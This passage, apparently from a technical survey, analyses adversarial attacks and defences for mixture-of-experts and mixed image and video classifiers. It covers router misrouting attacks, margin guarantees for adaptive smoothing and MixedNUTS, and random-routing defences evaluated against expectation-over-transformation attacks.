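The guided attack lowers accuracy from 49.78% to 18.13% at 8/255. To measure how much of this drop is due to misrouting, one could record which expert the router chooses for each attacked clip and run that expert on the clean clip. Any remaining drop in accuracy would come from the wrong choice of expert alone. The reverse control would run the expert chosen for the clean clip on the attacked clip.

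Both controls are necessary because the two effects may not be additive. For example, accuracy might be 50% without an attack, 44% when only the route changes, 40% when only the experts' input changes, and 18% when both change. Misrouting alone would then lower accuracy by 6 points and the perturbed input alone by 10, while the other 16 points would be lost only when a weaker expert received a perturbed clip. Wang and colleagues' main results include neither control.

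Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much damage depends on misrouting. The guided attack doesn't target the experts' outputs, so its perturbations probably harm the experts less than those of the attack that does. At 8/255, the stronger expert attack left 28.11%, 10 points more than the guided attack. At least 10 points of the guided attack's damage would then depend on misrouting, either alone or in combination with the perturbed clip. This assumes that the expert attack harmed the experts nearly as much as any perturbation could, which is uncertain.

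The effect of the perturbation budget also suggests misrouting. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 14/255 lowers accuracy by 8 points under the stronger expert attack, but by only 2 under the guided attack. Once the router has switched to the wrong expert, a larger perturbation can't usefully switch it again. Results change almost as little under PGD on the router, which lacks the guided attack's sensitivity term. That term rewards small perturbations, so it might also keep the guided attack from using the extra budget.

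Wrong routing can reduce accuracy even without an attacker. In *FaceMoE*, switching the experts on unattacked images reduced the share of faces whose best match was the right person from 76.18% to 69.68%. Removing any one of the three experts reduced it by only about a point, because each token normally goes to two experts and at least one of them remained. The 6.5-point loss from switching is substantial, but far smaller than the 32-point loss that the guided attack caused in the video model.

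Yoon and colleagues ran a more controlled test on language models. They took correct solutions to mathematics problems, changed the route of one token in one layer, and measured the probability that the model gave to the next token of the solution. For each token, they compared the standard route with 32 alternatives that used equally many experts. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 78.7% of the tokens were easy, meaning that the alternatives gave the correct next token an average probability above 90%, so changing the route typically did little harm.

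On the hardest 6.9% of tokens, the alternative routes gave the right continuation an average probability of 50% or less. The standard route gave it 40.2%, and the best alternative gave it 60.6%, so the choice of route mattered most where the model was unsure. However, the alternatives came from the router's 32 highest-scoring experts out of 128, so the test did not cover the lowest-scoring ones.

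The guided attack assumes that an expert the router scores lower is more vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues speculate. The attack's extra 5 or 6 points fit this idea but do not test it directly, and two other findings cast doubt on it. On the hardest tokens in Yoon and colleagues' test, the router's own choice was the best of the 33 routes only 0.8% of the time, compared with about 3% for a random choice. Pavlitska and colleagues likewise found gates that often failed to pick the most robust expert.

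With four experts, an attacker with full access can run the joint attack once for each possible target and keep any perturbation that works, instead of relying on the router's confidence. This takes four times as much computation and might leave less than 4.95%.

### Training the router, the experts and the whole model

Wang and colleagues turn their attacks into a training method with three steps in every epoch:

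1. Attack the router and train it to keep its original choice and respond less steeply.
2. Use a router attack to find the two experts that the router ranks highest on the attacked clip, then train those experts on perturbed clips.
3. Attack the whole model with the sensitivity attack and train all of it.

Steps 2 and 3 use the ordinary classification loss plus the sensitivity term, which training now minimizes. In step 2, the router's weights determine how much each expert's loss counts.

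The following results are for UCF-101 at a budget of 8/255. The scores for the model with ordinary adversarial training differ slightly from the earlier ones, apparently because it comes from another training run. AAT, an earlier method for video, adapts the strength of the training attacks.

| Model and training | Clean | AutoAttack | Guided router attack | Guided joint attack | GFLOPs per clip |
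| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense network, adversarial training | 54.51% | 23.30% | – | – | 4.790 |
| Mixture, adversarial training | 49.23% | 21.43% | 18.24% | 6.15% | 1.831 |
| Mixture, AAT | 49.67% | 22.20% | 5.93% | 0.00% | 1.831 |
| Mixture, step 3 only | 51.65% | 22.64% | 26.37% | 9.78% | 1.831 |
| Mixture, all three steps | 54.29% | 34.29% | 51.87% | 33.96% | 1.831 |

The AAT row shows that a standard test can be badly misleading. The AAT model kept 22.20% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly more than the ordinary mixture did, but the joint attack reduced its accuracy to zero.

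Training with all three steps raises accuracy under the joint attack to 33.96% at a budget of 8/255 and to 21.98% at 14/255. Step 3 alone reaches only 9.78% at 8/255, so training the components separately seems to matter a great deal, although the full method also gets more updates per epoch. At 8/255, the joint attack now lowers accuracy barely more than AutoAttack does, which suggests that the router is no longer an easy target. However, the training used closely related attacks, so a new attack designed for the finished model would be a better test.

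The trained mixture needs 62% less computation per clip than the dense network and has almost the same clean accuracy. This saving applies only to running the model. Each training epoch contains three rounds of attacks and updates, which should take considerably more computation than one ordinary round. At a perturbation budget of 10/255, the full method, which trains with the sensitivity attack, kept 33.63% accuracy under PGD, about 5.5 points more than when it trained with PGD instead.

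The guided router attack now lowers accuracy by only 2.4 points from the clean score. The router's measured sensitivity under this attack fell from 261.8 with ordinary adversarial training to 0.823. This low sensitivity could mean that the router distinguishes clips reliably, but a router that sent every clip to the same expert would also be very stable. Measuring the share of clips that each expert receives would tell these cases apart, which matters because Pavlitska and colleagues saw routing collapse during adversarial training.

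### Experts for different kinds of perturbation

An attacker of Zhang and Wang's Robust CurveMoE doesn't need to guess which expert is weak, because an ℓ∞ attack can try to steer inputs to the expert for ℓ1 perturbations. The model also has one expert for clean images and one for perturbations limited by the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean distance, restricts concentrated changes more than ℓ1 does and widespread changes more than ℓ∞ does.

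Zhang and Wang get these experts from a curve of models. They first train one network against ℓ1 attacks and another against ℓ∞ attacks, with parameters θ₁ and θ₂. They then connect the two by

θ(t) = (1 − t)² θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) ω + t² θ₂,

where t runs from 0 to 1. Only ω changes during this stage. Training repeatedly picks a random t and improves that model against the strongest of the three kinds of attack. At t = 0.5, for example, the model is a quarter θ₁, half ω and a quarter θ₂. Models near each end keep more of that end's robustness, while ℓ2 robustness peaks in between.

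The selection rule then compares each model's worst robust accuracy with the highest such value on the curve. Suppose one model has 30% accuracy against ℓ1 and 19% against ℓ∞, another has 40% and 10%, and both do worst against ℓ∞. If 19% is the highest worst accuracy on the curve, a tolerance of 2 points excludes the second model. A tolerance of 10 points admits it, and it becomes the ℓ1 expert because its ℓ1 accuracy is higher.

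The finished network has separate experts only in the layers most sensitive to attacks (three by default), rather than four complete models. Each of these layers has its own top-1 router, and all routes share the other layers. Further training then adjusts the experts and routers while the shared layers stay fixed.

Zhang and Wang's steering attack maximises

L_cls + 0.8 · L_rt.

The first term rises when the ℓ1 expert misclassifies the image, and the second rises when the router favours that expert. This attack resembles Wang and colleagues' joint attack, but it targets an expert with a known weakness instead of the one with the lowest routing weight. On CIFAR-100, a looser tolerance improved most ordinary scores but made this attack more effective.

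| Tolerance | Clean | ℓ1 AutoAttack | ℓ2 AutoAttack | ℓ∞ AutoAttack | Steering attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 58.34% | 28.40% | 36.48% | 19.71% | 14.58% |
| 5 points | 61.28% | 31.15% | 36.23% | 21.45% | 9.96% |
| 10 points | 62.73% | 31.65% | 36.68% | 22.29% | 9.74% |

Nearly all the damage appears between tolerances of 2 and 5 points. On ImageNet-100 the decline is more gradual, with 31.79% left at a tolerance of 5 points and 15.67% at 10. This attack, too, combines misrouting with an attack on the expert. Repeating it without the routing term would show how much the steering adds, but Zhang and Wang report results only for a weight of 0.8.

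The ImageNet-100 result also suggests that the rule offers no firm guarantee. ERMC, an earlier method that uses a single model from such a curve, has a worst score of 40.46% on that dataset. If the best model on the new curve was similar, a tolerance of 10 points would admit only models that score at least about 30% against every kind of attack. The score under the steering attack was half that. One possible reason is that the rule tests complete models, whereas an expert contains only a few layers from its model and is combined with shared layers from another.

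Even under the strict tolerance, the model's main advantage is in doubt. Zhang and Wang compare methods by Union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under all three kinds of attack. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) recommends this type of measure for security because an attacker can choose the worst perturbation for each image. On CIFAR-100, Robust CurveMoE scores 18.23%, against 15.86% for ERMC and 15.21% for MSD, which trains a single network against all three kinds. But the steering attack is an ℓ∞ attack, so any image misclassified under it should also count against Union accuracy. If it used the same budget as the others, Robust CurveMoE's true Union accuracy is at most 14.58%, below the reported scores of both older methods. Those methods have no router to steer, so this attack can't lower their scores.

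## Mixing an accurate and a robust classifier within fixed limits

A designer can accept that an attacker will sometimes fool the gate and limit how much harm this does. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that runs two complete image classifiers and takes a weighted average of their output probabilities. One classifier is accurate but easy to attack, and the other is robust but less accurate. A gate sets their weights for each image, and the designer can set a minimum weight for the robust classifier. If that minimum is high enough and the robust classifier stays correct and confident under attack, the mixture will be right even if the attacker controls both the gate and the accurate classifier.

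### What the gate reads and sets

Call the accurate classifier g and the robust one h, and let gᵢ(x) and hᵢ(x) be the probabilities they give to class i. The mixture's probability for that class is

(1 − α) gᵢ(x) + α hᵢ(x).

The gate, called the mixing network, sets α between 0 and 1. α should be low on clean images, where g is more likely to be right, and high on images altered to fool g. It should also be low when the attack targets h alone, because perturbations computed against h do little to g.

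To see which case matters most, Bai and colleagues attacked mixtures with various constant values of α and then ran g and h separately on the attacked images. The robust classifier, h, did better than g until α exceeded 0.9967. An attack on the mixture itself therefore nearly always hurts g more than h, so the gate's main task is to distinguish clean images from attacked ones, as RobustDet's discriminator does.

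The mixing network is based on a ResNet-18 and reads features from both classifiers at two depths, after the first convolution and after the second block. It adapts a 2017 detector of adversarial images that read features from only one network. Carlini and Wagner had already cut that detector's success rate to nearly zero by attacking it and the classifier together. Bai and colleagues hoped that a second set of features and more varied training attacks would make their version harder to fool.

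### The margin that protects the mixture

Let y be the right class, and suppose h gives it at least m more probability than any other class, for every perturbation within the budget. The mixture's lead for y over another class i is then

(1 − α)(g_y − gᵢ) + α(h_y − hᵢ) ≥ −(1 − α) + αm,

because the worst g can do is give class i a probability of 1 and y a probability of 0. The right-hand side is zero or more when

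m ≥ (1 − α)/α.

With α = 0.75, the margin has to be at least 0.25/0.75, or one third, and at exactly one third the two classes can tie. Suppose an attacked image makes g give a wrong class probability 1, while h gives the right class 0.60 and that wrong class 0.25. The mixture gives the right class 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.450 and the wrong class 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.4375, so it is still narrowly correct. If h instead gave them 0.55 and 0.30, a margin of 0.25, the wrong class would win by 0.475 to 0.4125. There is no guarantee when α is below 0.5, because the margin would have to exceed 1, which is impossible.

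Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, proved this for a constant α. The result also holds for a gate because the inequality applies to each perturbed image separately, with whatever α the gate gives that image. The required margin shrinks as α grows. If the gate can't take α below some floor, an attack on the gate can at worst push α down to that floor, so a margin that is sufficient at the floor is sufficient for every α the gate can give.

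The adaptive smoothing paper also has a theorem that turns the margin into a safe perturbation size. Let L_y and Lᵢ be the most that h's probabilities for the two classes can change per unit of perturbation. The prediction is then safe from any perturbation no larger than the smallest value, over the wrong classes i, of

[α(h_y − hᵢ) + α − 1] / [α(L_y + Lᵢ)].

Here h_y and hᵢ are the probabilities on the unperturbed image. Dividing the numerator and denominator by α gives h's margin minus (1 − α)/α, divided by L_y + Lᵢ. The new numerator is h's spare margin, and the denominator is how fast an attacker can reduce it. The result grows with α, so the lowest allowed α again gives the worst case. The theorem assumes a constant α, but Bai and colleagues note that it also covers a gate with a lower bound.

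All this depends on mixing probabilities rather than raw scores (logits), which have no upper bound. The accurate classifier can add at most 1 − α to the probability of any class, even when an attack has fooled it. RobustDet's discriminator had no such limits on the weights it assigned. A floor on those weights would not have given such a simple guarantee, because RobustDet blended kernels deep inside the network, where even a small share of a bad kernel can grow into a large error in later layers.

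### Whether real classifiers keep the margin

The guarantee requires proof that h keeps its margin against every perturbation in the budget, which adversarial training doesn't provide. An attack can be used to estimate the margin, but a better attack might find a smaller one.

Bai and colleagues tried to show that the theorem is useful for ordinary robust networks. For one trained on CIFAR-10, they estimated that a class's probability changes by at most 0.125 within a budget of 8/255, averaged over the ten classes. The total change could therefore reach 1.25, enough for the right class to lose about 0.6 and a single rival to gain about 0.6. A loss that large would wipe out almost any margin, so the estimate is weak support for the theorem's practical value.

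Randomised smoothing does come with a proof of robustness. It classifies many noisy copies of an image, 10,000 in these tests, and averages the results. Bai and colleagues used such a classifier as h and compared the mixture with an unmixed smoothed classifier of equal clean accuracy. Under the general theorem, the mixture had more certified images at large perturbation sizes and fewer at small ones. The unmixed classifier did better under a tighter bound made for smoothed classifiers. Bai and colleagues suspect that smoothed classifiers under large perturbations are often right by only a small margin, and so work poorly in a mixture with g.

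The empirical case is stronger, because adversarially trained classifiers tend to be more confident when they are right. The classifier g can overrule h only where h's margin is below (1 − α)/α. A good mixture therefore needs h to have large margins on attacked images that it classifies correctly and small margins on clean images that it gets wrong.

Bai and colleagues measured both margins for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. On images it classified correctly under AutoAttack, the margin averaged 0.774, with a median of 0.933. On clean images it misclassified, the margin averaged 0.434, with a median of 0.378. At α = 0.75 the threshold is 0.333, so g can correct fewer than half of h's mistakes on clean images. Lowering α to 0.7 raises the threshold to 0.43, which lets g correct more of these mistakes but also puts more of h's correct answers at risk under attack.

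Tests with a constant α fit the theory well. Under a PGD attack on the whole mixture, accuracy was near zero for low α and rose quickly around α = 0.5 to more than 30%, about two-thirds of h's accuracy alone.

### Training the gate on attacks against it

Bai and colleagues keep both classifiers fixed and train only the mixing network, using two losses. The first, CE, is the usual classification loss of the mixture. The second, BCE, treats the choice of α as binary, with a target of 0 if g is the better classifier for the image and 1 if h is.

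The first loss alone would mislead the gate because h has partly memorised its training images. In one example, h classified 93.01% of attacked training images correctly but only 45.55% of attacked test images. During training, h therefore seems to cope with attacks aimed at it, and the gate has little reason to learn when g would do better. The second loss avoids this problem but treats all images alike, even though the choice of α matters much more for some than for others. The full loss combines them:

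c₁ · CE + c₂ · BCE + c₃ · CE · BCE.

The best setting tested was c₁ = 0, c₂ = 1.5 and c₃ = 0.2, which reduces the loss to (1.5 + 0.2 CE) · BCE. The classification loss therefore helped mainly by giving more weight to images the mixture got wrong.

The training images include both clean images and images attacked with random budgets and numbers of steps. The attack objective also includes a randomly weighted term that rewards lowering α so that the mixture relies on g. Bai and colleagues let α range from 0 to 1 during training, even when the finished gate will have a floor, so that the attacks can exploit the gate fully. This set of attacks is much broader than the one used to train RobustDet's discriminator.

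They trained three versions of the gate on progressively stronger attacks and tested each version against all the attacks. The table gives the results for CIFAR-100 at a budget of 8/255. The last column shows the results for AutoAttack with an added component designed to lower α.

| Classifier | Clean | PGD, gate's gradient hidden | PGD, full gradient | AutoAttack | AutoAttack aimed at the gate |
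| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust classifier h alone | 69.17% | – | 40.86% | 36.98% | – |
| Gate trained on PGD, its gradient hidden | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% | 23.78% |
| Gate trained on PGD, full gradient | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% | 26.17% |
| Gate trained on AutoAttack | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% | 32.80% |

In the second row, the classifiers, budget and number of steps stay the same, so the 9.5-point drop in accuracy comes from letting the attacker follow the gate's gradient. Training the gate on AutoAttack removes most of this weakness. The mixture is still 4 points less accurate than h under AutoAttack, but it is almost 12 points more accurate on clean inputs. On CIFAR-10, with the gate trained on AutoAttack, accuracy under that attack fell further, from 53.09% to 42.78%, while clean accuracy rose from 84.92% to 91.51%.

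Aiming AutoAttack at the gate made almost no difference, whereas a similar change made Wang and colleagues' attack on video models far stronger. One likely reason is that α varies smoothly, unlike their router's choice of a single expert, so the attacker can already use the ordinary loss to find how to shift it. The gate was also trained on attacks that included a term for lowering α, so it already had some training against this kind of attack.

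### How much the gate adds

Bai, Anderson and colleagues then built three mixtures from stronger classifiers and restricted α to a narrow range. The margin in the last column follows from the lower end of that range.

| Dataset | h alone: clean / AutoAttack | Mixture: clean / AutoAttack | Range of α | Margin needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.25% / 70.69% | 95.23% / 68.06% | 0.96–1 | 0.04 |
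| CIFAR-100, first h | 75.22% / 42.67% | 85.21% / 38.72% | 0.84–0.99 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100, second h | 69.17% / 36.98% | 80.18% / 35.15% | 0.815–0.915 | 0.23 |

Gaining 10 points on clean CIFAR-100 images is worth losing 4 under attack. AutoAttack's gradient-free component changed very few predictions here, so the robustness probably doesn't come from hidden gradients. Bai and colleagues also report that their mixture was more robust than h alone on an outside benchmark, OODRobustBench, against kinds of attack not used in training.

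The margins in the table are harder to meet than they look. In these models, Bai and colleagues also scaled g's logits up and h's down, which makes h less confident, and the guarantee applies to the margin after scaling. For example, if h's logits for two classes differ by 3 and the other classes are negligible, its margin is 0.91. Dividing the logits by 3 reduces the margin to 0.46.

The gate can't do much within these ranges. On CIFAR-10, it can shift only 4% of the total weight. A constant α equal to the floor would give the same guarantee and should do about as well on clean images, where the gate normally pushes α toward the floor. The gate can, however, add robustness on attacked images that h classifies correctly by a small margin. In the first CIFAR-100 mixture, these are mostly images with margins between 0.01 and 0.19, which a fooled g could overturn at α = 0.84 but not at 0.99.

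Bai and colleagues compared the gate with a constant α on CIFAR-10, adjusting both to 90% clean accuracy. Under PGD, accuracy was 52.6% with the constant and 55.1% with the gate, or 55.7% after they rescaled the gate's output. With a less suitable training loss, the gate's accuracy was only 52.8%. The gain may be larger in a fully tuned model, since one model with a gate in the main tests had 92.07% clean accuracy and 57.09% under PGD. But AutoAttack reduced that model's accuracy to 40.02%, well below that of h, and there is no matching figure for a constant α. So the gate helped by a few points against the kind of attack it was trained on, but its value against stronger attacks is less clear.

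### Replacing the gate with better confidence

A year later, some of the same researchers dropped the gate. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, use a constant α and change how confident h is. They want its margins to be larger where it is usually right and smaller where it is usually wrong, without changing its answers. They first standardise h's logits to get z, and then compute

s · |u|ᵖ · sign(u), where u = GELU(z + c).

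GELU is a smooth function that pushes negative values towards zero, and s, p and c are constants. Much of the effect comes from the power p, which can make a clear preference clearer without widening a near tie. With p = 2 and s = 1, values of u of 2 and 1 become 4 and 1, so the gap grows from 1 to 3. Values of 0.5 and 0.4 become 0.25 and 0.16, so the gap shrinks slightly.

They also have g assign probability 1 to its top class. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, which already covers the worst case for g, and it helps g correct h's errors on clean images.

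A search over 512 combinations then picks the constants. For each combination, it finds the margin that 98.5% of h's correct answers under attack reach (99% for ImageNet) and sets α to require that margin. If the margin is 0.25, for example, α is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The search keeps the combination that best allows g to correct h's mistakes. The search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop, but it first requires an attack on 1,000 images, which takes about an hour on one graphics processor for CIFAR-100 and almost three hours for ImageNet.

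With the same two classifiers on CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy over h and lost 0.87 points under attack, while adaptive smoothing gained 9.99 and lost 3.95. MixedNUTS gets most of the gain in clean accuracy with no gate to train or attack. On ImageNet, it made 12.14% fewer errors than h on clean images and 2.62% more under attack. Bai and colleagues note that one could also add a mixing network to MixedNUTS.

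All these mixtures keep two classifiers in memory and run both on every image, so they lose the main saving of hard gating. The extra computation depends on the relative sizes of g and h. MixedNUTS needed as little as 24.79% more computation than h alone, because h, the robust classifier, was already very large. To check whether size explained the benefit, Bai and colleagues trained a single robust network as large as a whole mixture. It did no better than the smaller original, though they suspect that the training schedule didn't suit the larger network.

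### A constant weight with a less confident robust model

Zhang and colleagues, whose tests of separate attacks on routers and experts found undefended experts very fragile, also built a dual model. It mixes an ordinary mixture of experts with one they had made robust:

(1 − α) F_S(x) + α F_R(x),

where α is a constant of at least 0.5. They adapted the theorem from adaptive smoothing to this model. If m is the robust half's margin on the clean image, the safe perturbation size is the smallest value, over the wrong classes k, of

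[αm + α − 1] / [α Σ (2rᵢ + aᵢ(Lᵢʸ + Lᵢᵏ))].

The numerator is the same as before. The denominator breaks the robust half's sensitivity into parts: rᵢ is how fast the router's weight for expert i can change, aᵢ is that weight, and Lᵢʸ and Lᵢᵏ are how fast the expert's scores for the right class and for class k can change. Like their bound for a single mixture, this bound doesn't cover the abrupt switching of the router they tested.

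On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.7, the dual model classified 89.81% of clean images correctly and 67.81% under PGD. The table gives the results under AutoAttack, including attacks that targeted only one half of the model. A second version, described below, uses joint training.

| Dual model, α = 0.7 | Clean | Attack on the whole | Attack on the robust half | Attack on the standard half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
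| CIFAR-10, halves trained separately | 89.81% | 33.64% | 34.20% | 14.34% |
| CIFAR-10, joint training | 92.29% | 54.55% | 51.13% | 45.55% |
| TinyImageNet, halves trained separately | 80.74% | 51.27% | 56.25% | 26.88% |
| TinyImageNet, joint training | 84.91% | 52.91% | 60.98% | 28.82% |

The attack on the standard classifier is the strongest in every row, so the first model's true robust accuracy is at most 14.34%. The robust classifier alone kept 54.36% accuracy under AutoAttack. Giving 30% of the weight to the undefended standard classifier therefore lowered robust accuracy by at least 40 percentage points.

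This is consistent with the margin guarantee. At α = 0.7 the robust half needs a margin of 0.43. The dual model correctly classifies every image on which the robust half keeps that margin, whatever the standard half does (assuming both halves output probabilities, as the bound requires). Since the dual model classified only 14.34% of the images correctly, the condition for the guarantee fails on at least 85% of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the robust half lacks confidence. A guarantee requires an α of at least 0.5, but the α that protects a model depends on the margins of its robust half.

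Zhang and colleagues tried to raise those margins by training the two halves together. One step trains the robust half on attacked images with their earlier loss, which also strengthens the second-ranked expert. The next step trains both halves to improve the dual model's accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the three scores rose from 14.34% to 45.55%, and clean accuracy slightly exceeded that of the standard half alone. The margins grew in all ten classes, but by only 1.25% to 14.42%. That seems too small to explain the 31-point gain, so joint training may also have made the standard half less harmful under attack. On TinyImageNet, the lowest score rose by only 2 points, to 28.82%, well below the 46.32% the robust half scored under its most damaging PGD attack.

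## Choosing the route at random

A designer can keep an attacker from knowing which configuration will run by having the model draw it at random after the input arrives. The attacker then has to choose a perturbation without knowing which parameters will process it. Han, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the "Immunity" of Mixture-of-Experts Networks for Adversarial Defense*, built an image classifier on this idea that kept 54.72% accuracy under PGD, compared with 38.10% for an ordinary network. But their tests don't show that the random gate caused the gain, and the attack was probably too weak to show much robustness. Several earlier random defences also looked strong at first but failed against attacks designed for randomness.

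### How much a random draw can protect

Suppose a model picks one of five configurations for each input, all equally likely. If a perturbation fools three of them, one attempt succeeds 60% of the time. If the attacker can submit the image three times and the model draws again each time, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, or 93.6%.

Even a perturbation that fools only one of the five routes has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Random routing therefore protects much less when an attacker can keep retrying, as with an upload filter that accepts any number of submissions. The same arithmetic applies to other random defences, such as shuffling the requests in a batch.

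If an attacker gets one attempt, the model's accuracy on an image under the best possible attack is one minus the largest share of configurations that any single perturbation can fool. If each of the five configurations has some perturbation that fools it, this accuracy is at most 80%, and it reaches 80% only if no perturbation fools more than one. If one perturbation fools all five, choosing at random doesn't help. Randomness is useful only when no single perturbation fools most of the configurations, so the number of configurations matters less than how much their weaknesses differ.

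In *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019) define robustness in nearly these terms. They create many random versions of a protected network and count how many adversarial images fool at least a given share of those versions. Of the four noise-based defences they tested, the simplest, which adds noise only to the input, did best. But their measure uses perturbations computed on the unprotected network, so it is weak evidence of how well the defences resist an adaptive attacker who knows about the noise.

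### Immunity's Random Switch Gate

Immunity has five experts, each a complete image classifier, and a soft gate that weights their outputs. The main version uses GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, for every expert. Training sets the gate's parameters in the usual way, but when the finished model runs, the Random Switch Gate randomly permutes them. Han and colleagues don't specify which parameters are permuted. The simplest reading is that the experts swap weights. If the gate computes weights of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, the expert that would have received 0.60 may get 0.04 instead. There are 120 ways to assign five weights to five experts.

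Random routing works on clean images only if every expert is a good classifier on its own, so the training loss includes a classification loss for each expert. Two other losses use heatmaps that show which parts of the image influenced each expert's prediction. A mutual-information loss encourages the experts to rely on different parts of the image, and a position-stability loss keeps the distances between the centres of their heatmaps similar from image to image. Han and colleagues reason that networks with the same design but different starting weights have different weaknesses, so an attacker would have to find one that the experts share.

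If all 120 orders are equally likely, each expert receives each of the five weights equally often, so the average output over all the orders is the plain average of the five experts' outputs, whatever weights the gate computes. An attacker therefore gains little by manipulating the gate, but the model can no longer send an image to the expert that suits it best.

The amount of randomness also depends on the weights. If the gate gives every expert a weight of 0.2, shuffling the weights changes nothing and the model is deterministic. If it gives one expert nearly all the weight, shuffling amounts to picking an expert at random. Han and colleagues don't report how uneven the weights are.

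### What the tests of Immunity leave open

These results are for CIFAR-10 with standard training and an attack budget of 8/255. BIM repeats the single-step FGSM attack in smaller steps, and both BIM and PGD use 20 steps.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One GoogLeNet | 95.01% | 47.64% | 45.39% | 38.10% |
| Plain mixture of experts | 94.74% | 53.26% | 55.54% | 48.44% |
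| Mixture with mutual-information loss | 93.19% | 58.91% | 60.90% | 52.02% |
| Mixture with position-stability loss | 93.58% | 55.42% | 58.99% | 49.87% |
| Immunity, with both losses | 93.46% | 60.24% | 62.19% | 54.72% |

After adversarial training, Immunity was also more accurate under PGD than a single GoogLeNet, at 59.81% compared with 50.09%. With standard training on CIFAR-100, the accuracies were 40.62% and 24.80%.

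The ablation doesn't isolate the random gate, because no two rows differ only in whether the gate shuffles its parameters. It's unclear whether the plain mixture includes the Random Switch Gate. Used separately, the two extra losses add 3.58 and 1.43 points to the plain mixture under PGD. If only the full Immunity model has the gate, about 1.3 points of its gain over the plain mixture are left for the gate and any interaction between the losses. If every mixture has the gate, its contribution is part of the 10-point difference between one GoogLeNet and the plain mixture, which also reflects using five networks instead of one. Han and colleagues consider the mutual-information loss the most important component.

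A bigger problem is that the undefended GoogLeNet kept 38.10% accuracy. Comparable networks elsewhere fall to about zero at this budget, as did the undefended convolutional mixture in the AdvMoE study. *Ensemble-in-One* (Cai, Ning and colleagues, 2021) attacked ordinary ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 using PGD with 50 steps and five random starts. Their accuracy fell to 0.1% at a budget of 0.01, about a third of 8/255, and to 0% at 0.02. An attack that leaves an undefended network with 38% accuracy probably overstates Immunity's robustness too.

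Image normalisation might explain the weak attack. Han and colleagues normalised their images, which on CIFAR-10 divides pixel values by roughly 0.2. If they applied the 8/255 budget after this step, it would correspond to only about 1.6/255 in the original pixels. They don't say in the paper whether they did.

The table also shows single-step FGSM doing more damage to Immunity than 20-step BIM, leaving it with 60.24% accuracy rather than 62.19%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists this pattern among the signs that an attack is failing to follow the gradient, since more steps should make an attack stronger. All four mixtures show the pattern, but the single GoogLeNet doesn't. A gate that shuffles between steps could cause it, because each gradient would then come from a different configuration.

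### Attacking the average

The standard response to a random defence is expectation over transformation (EOT), in which the attacker optimises the average over the random draws instead of the result of one draw. If r is the random choice and L the loss, the attacker needs the gradient of the average loss. This equals the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[L(x, r)] = E[∇ₓ L(x, r)].

The attacker can estimate the right-hand side by running the model several times at each step and averaging the gradients. Suppose raising a pixel increases the loss by some amount in three of five configurations and lowers it by the same amount in the other two. The gradient from one random configuration points the wrong way 40% of the time, while the average over all five is smaller but points the right way.

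*Obfuscated Gradients* used EOT to break two random defences that had looked robust. The first, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off some of a network's neurons, and its designers had tested it with only a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at each step reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031, roughly 8/255. The second randomly resizes and pads each image before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack used a small fixed set of resizing patterns and left 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet. They had dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible", but EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

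The attacks also succeeded under a much stricter test, which counts an image as fooled only if the model misclassifies it in all ten of ten trials. A perturbation that fools 60% of the configurations would pass this test only 0.6% of the time. Accuracy still fell below 10% for the pruned network and to 0.0% for the resizing defence. The randomness made the gradients noisy, but nearly every image still had a perturbation that worked against almost any random draw.

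Han and colleagues do not describe an attack that averages over the shuffles. If the experts only swap weights, such an attack would take little compute, because the 120 orders all combine the same five outputs. An attacker could run each expert once and then compute the average loss exactly.

### Random switching and random gated networks

Immunity always runs all five experts, but other designs randomly choose which of a network's parameters to run. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) splits a network into consecutive blocks and stores several versions of each block, called channels. For every input, a switch picks one channel per block at random. Two blocks with 30 channels each give 900 possible paths. Because the switch ignores the input, an attacker can't influence its choice by altering the input.

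To make every path work, the channels of the first block are trained separately and then frozen. The channels of the next block are trained while the first block switches at random, so they learn to handle the output of any first-block channel.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, PGD made the random switching model give the attacker's chosen wrong answer 51.1% of the time, or 54.5% with a different loss. The same attacks succeeded every time against stochastic activation pruning and two other random defences. Averaging ten gradients per step made the attacks on random switching only slightly stronger, and averaging more than ten did not help significantly. Attacking one fixed path worked less well than attacking the random model. These results are better evidence than Immunity's because they include an attack that averages gradients.

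The evaluation still leaves room for doubt, because an attacker who would accept any wrong answer should succeed more often than one who needs a particular answer. The appendix also gives a PGD step size of 0.1. If that uses the same scale as the budget, each step is about three times the whole budget, and a search that coarse had made RobustDet look much more robust than it was.

Wang and colleagues also found that PGD did worse against defences whose gradients varied more from one random draw to the next. This variation makes a successful perturbation harder to find, but one may still exist.

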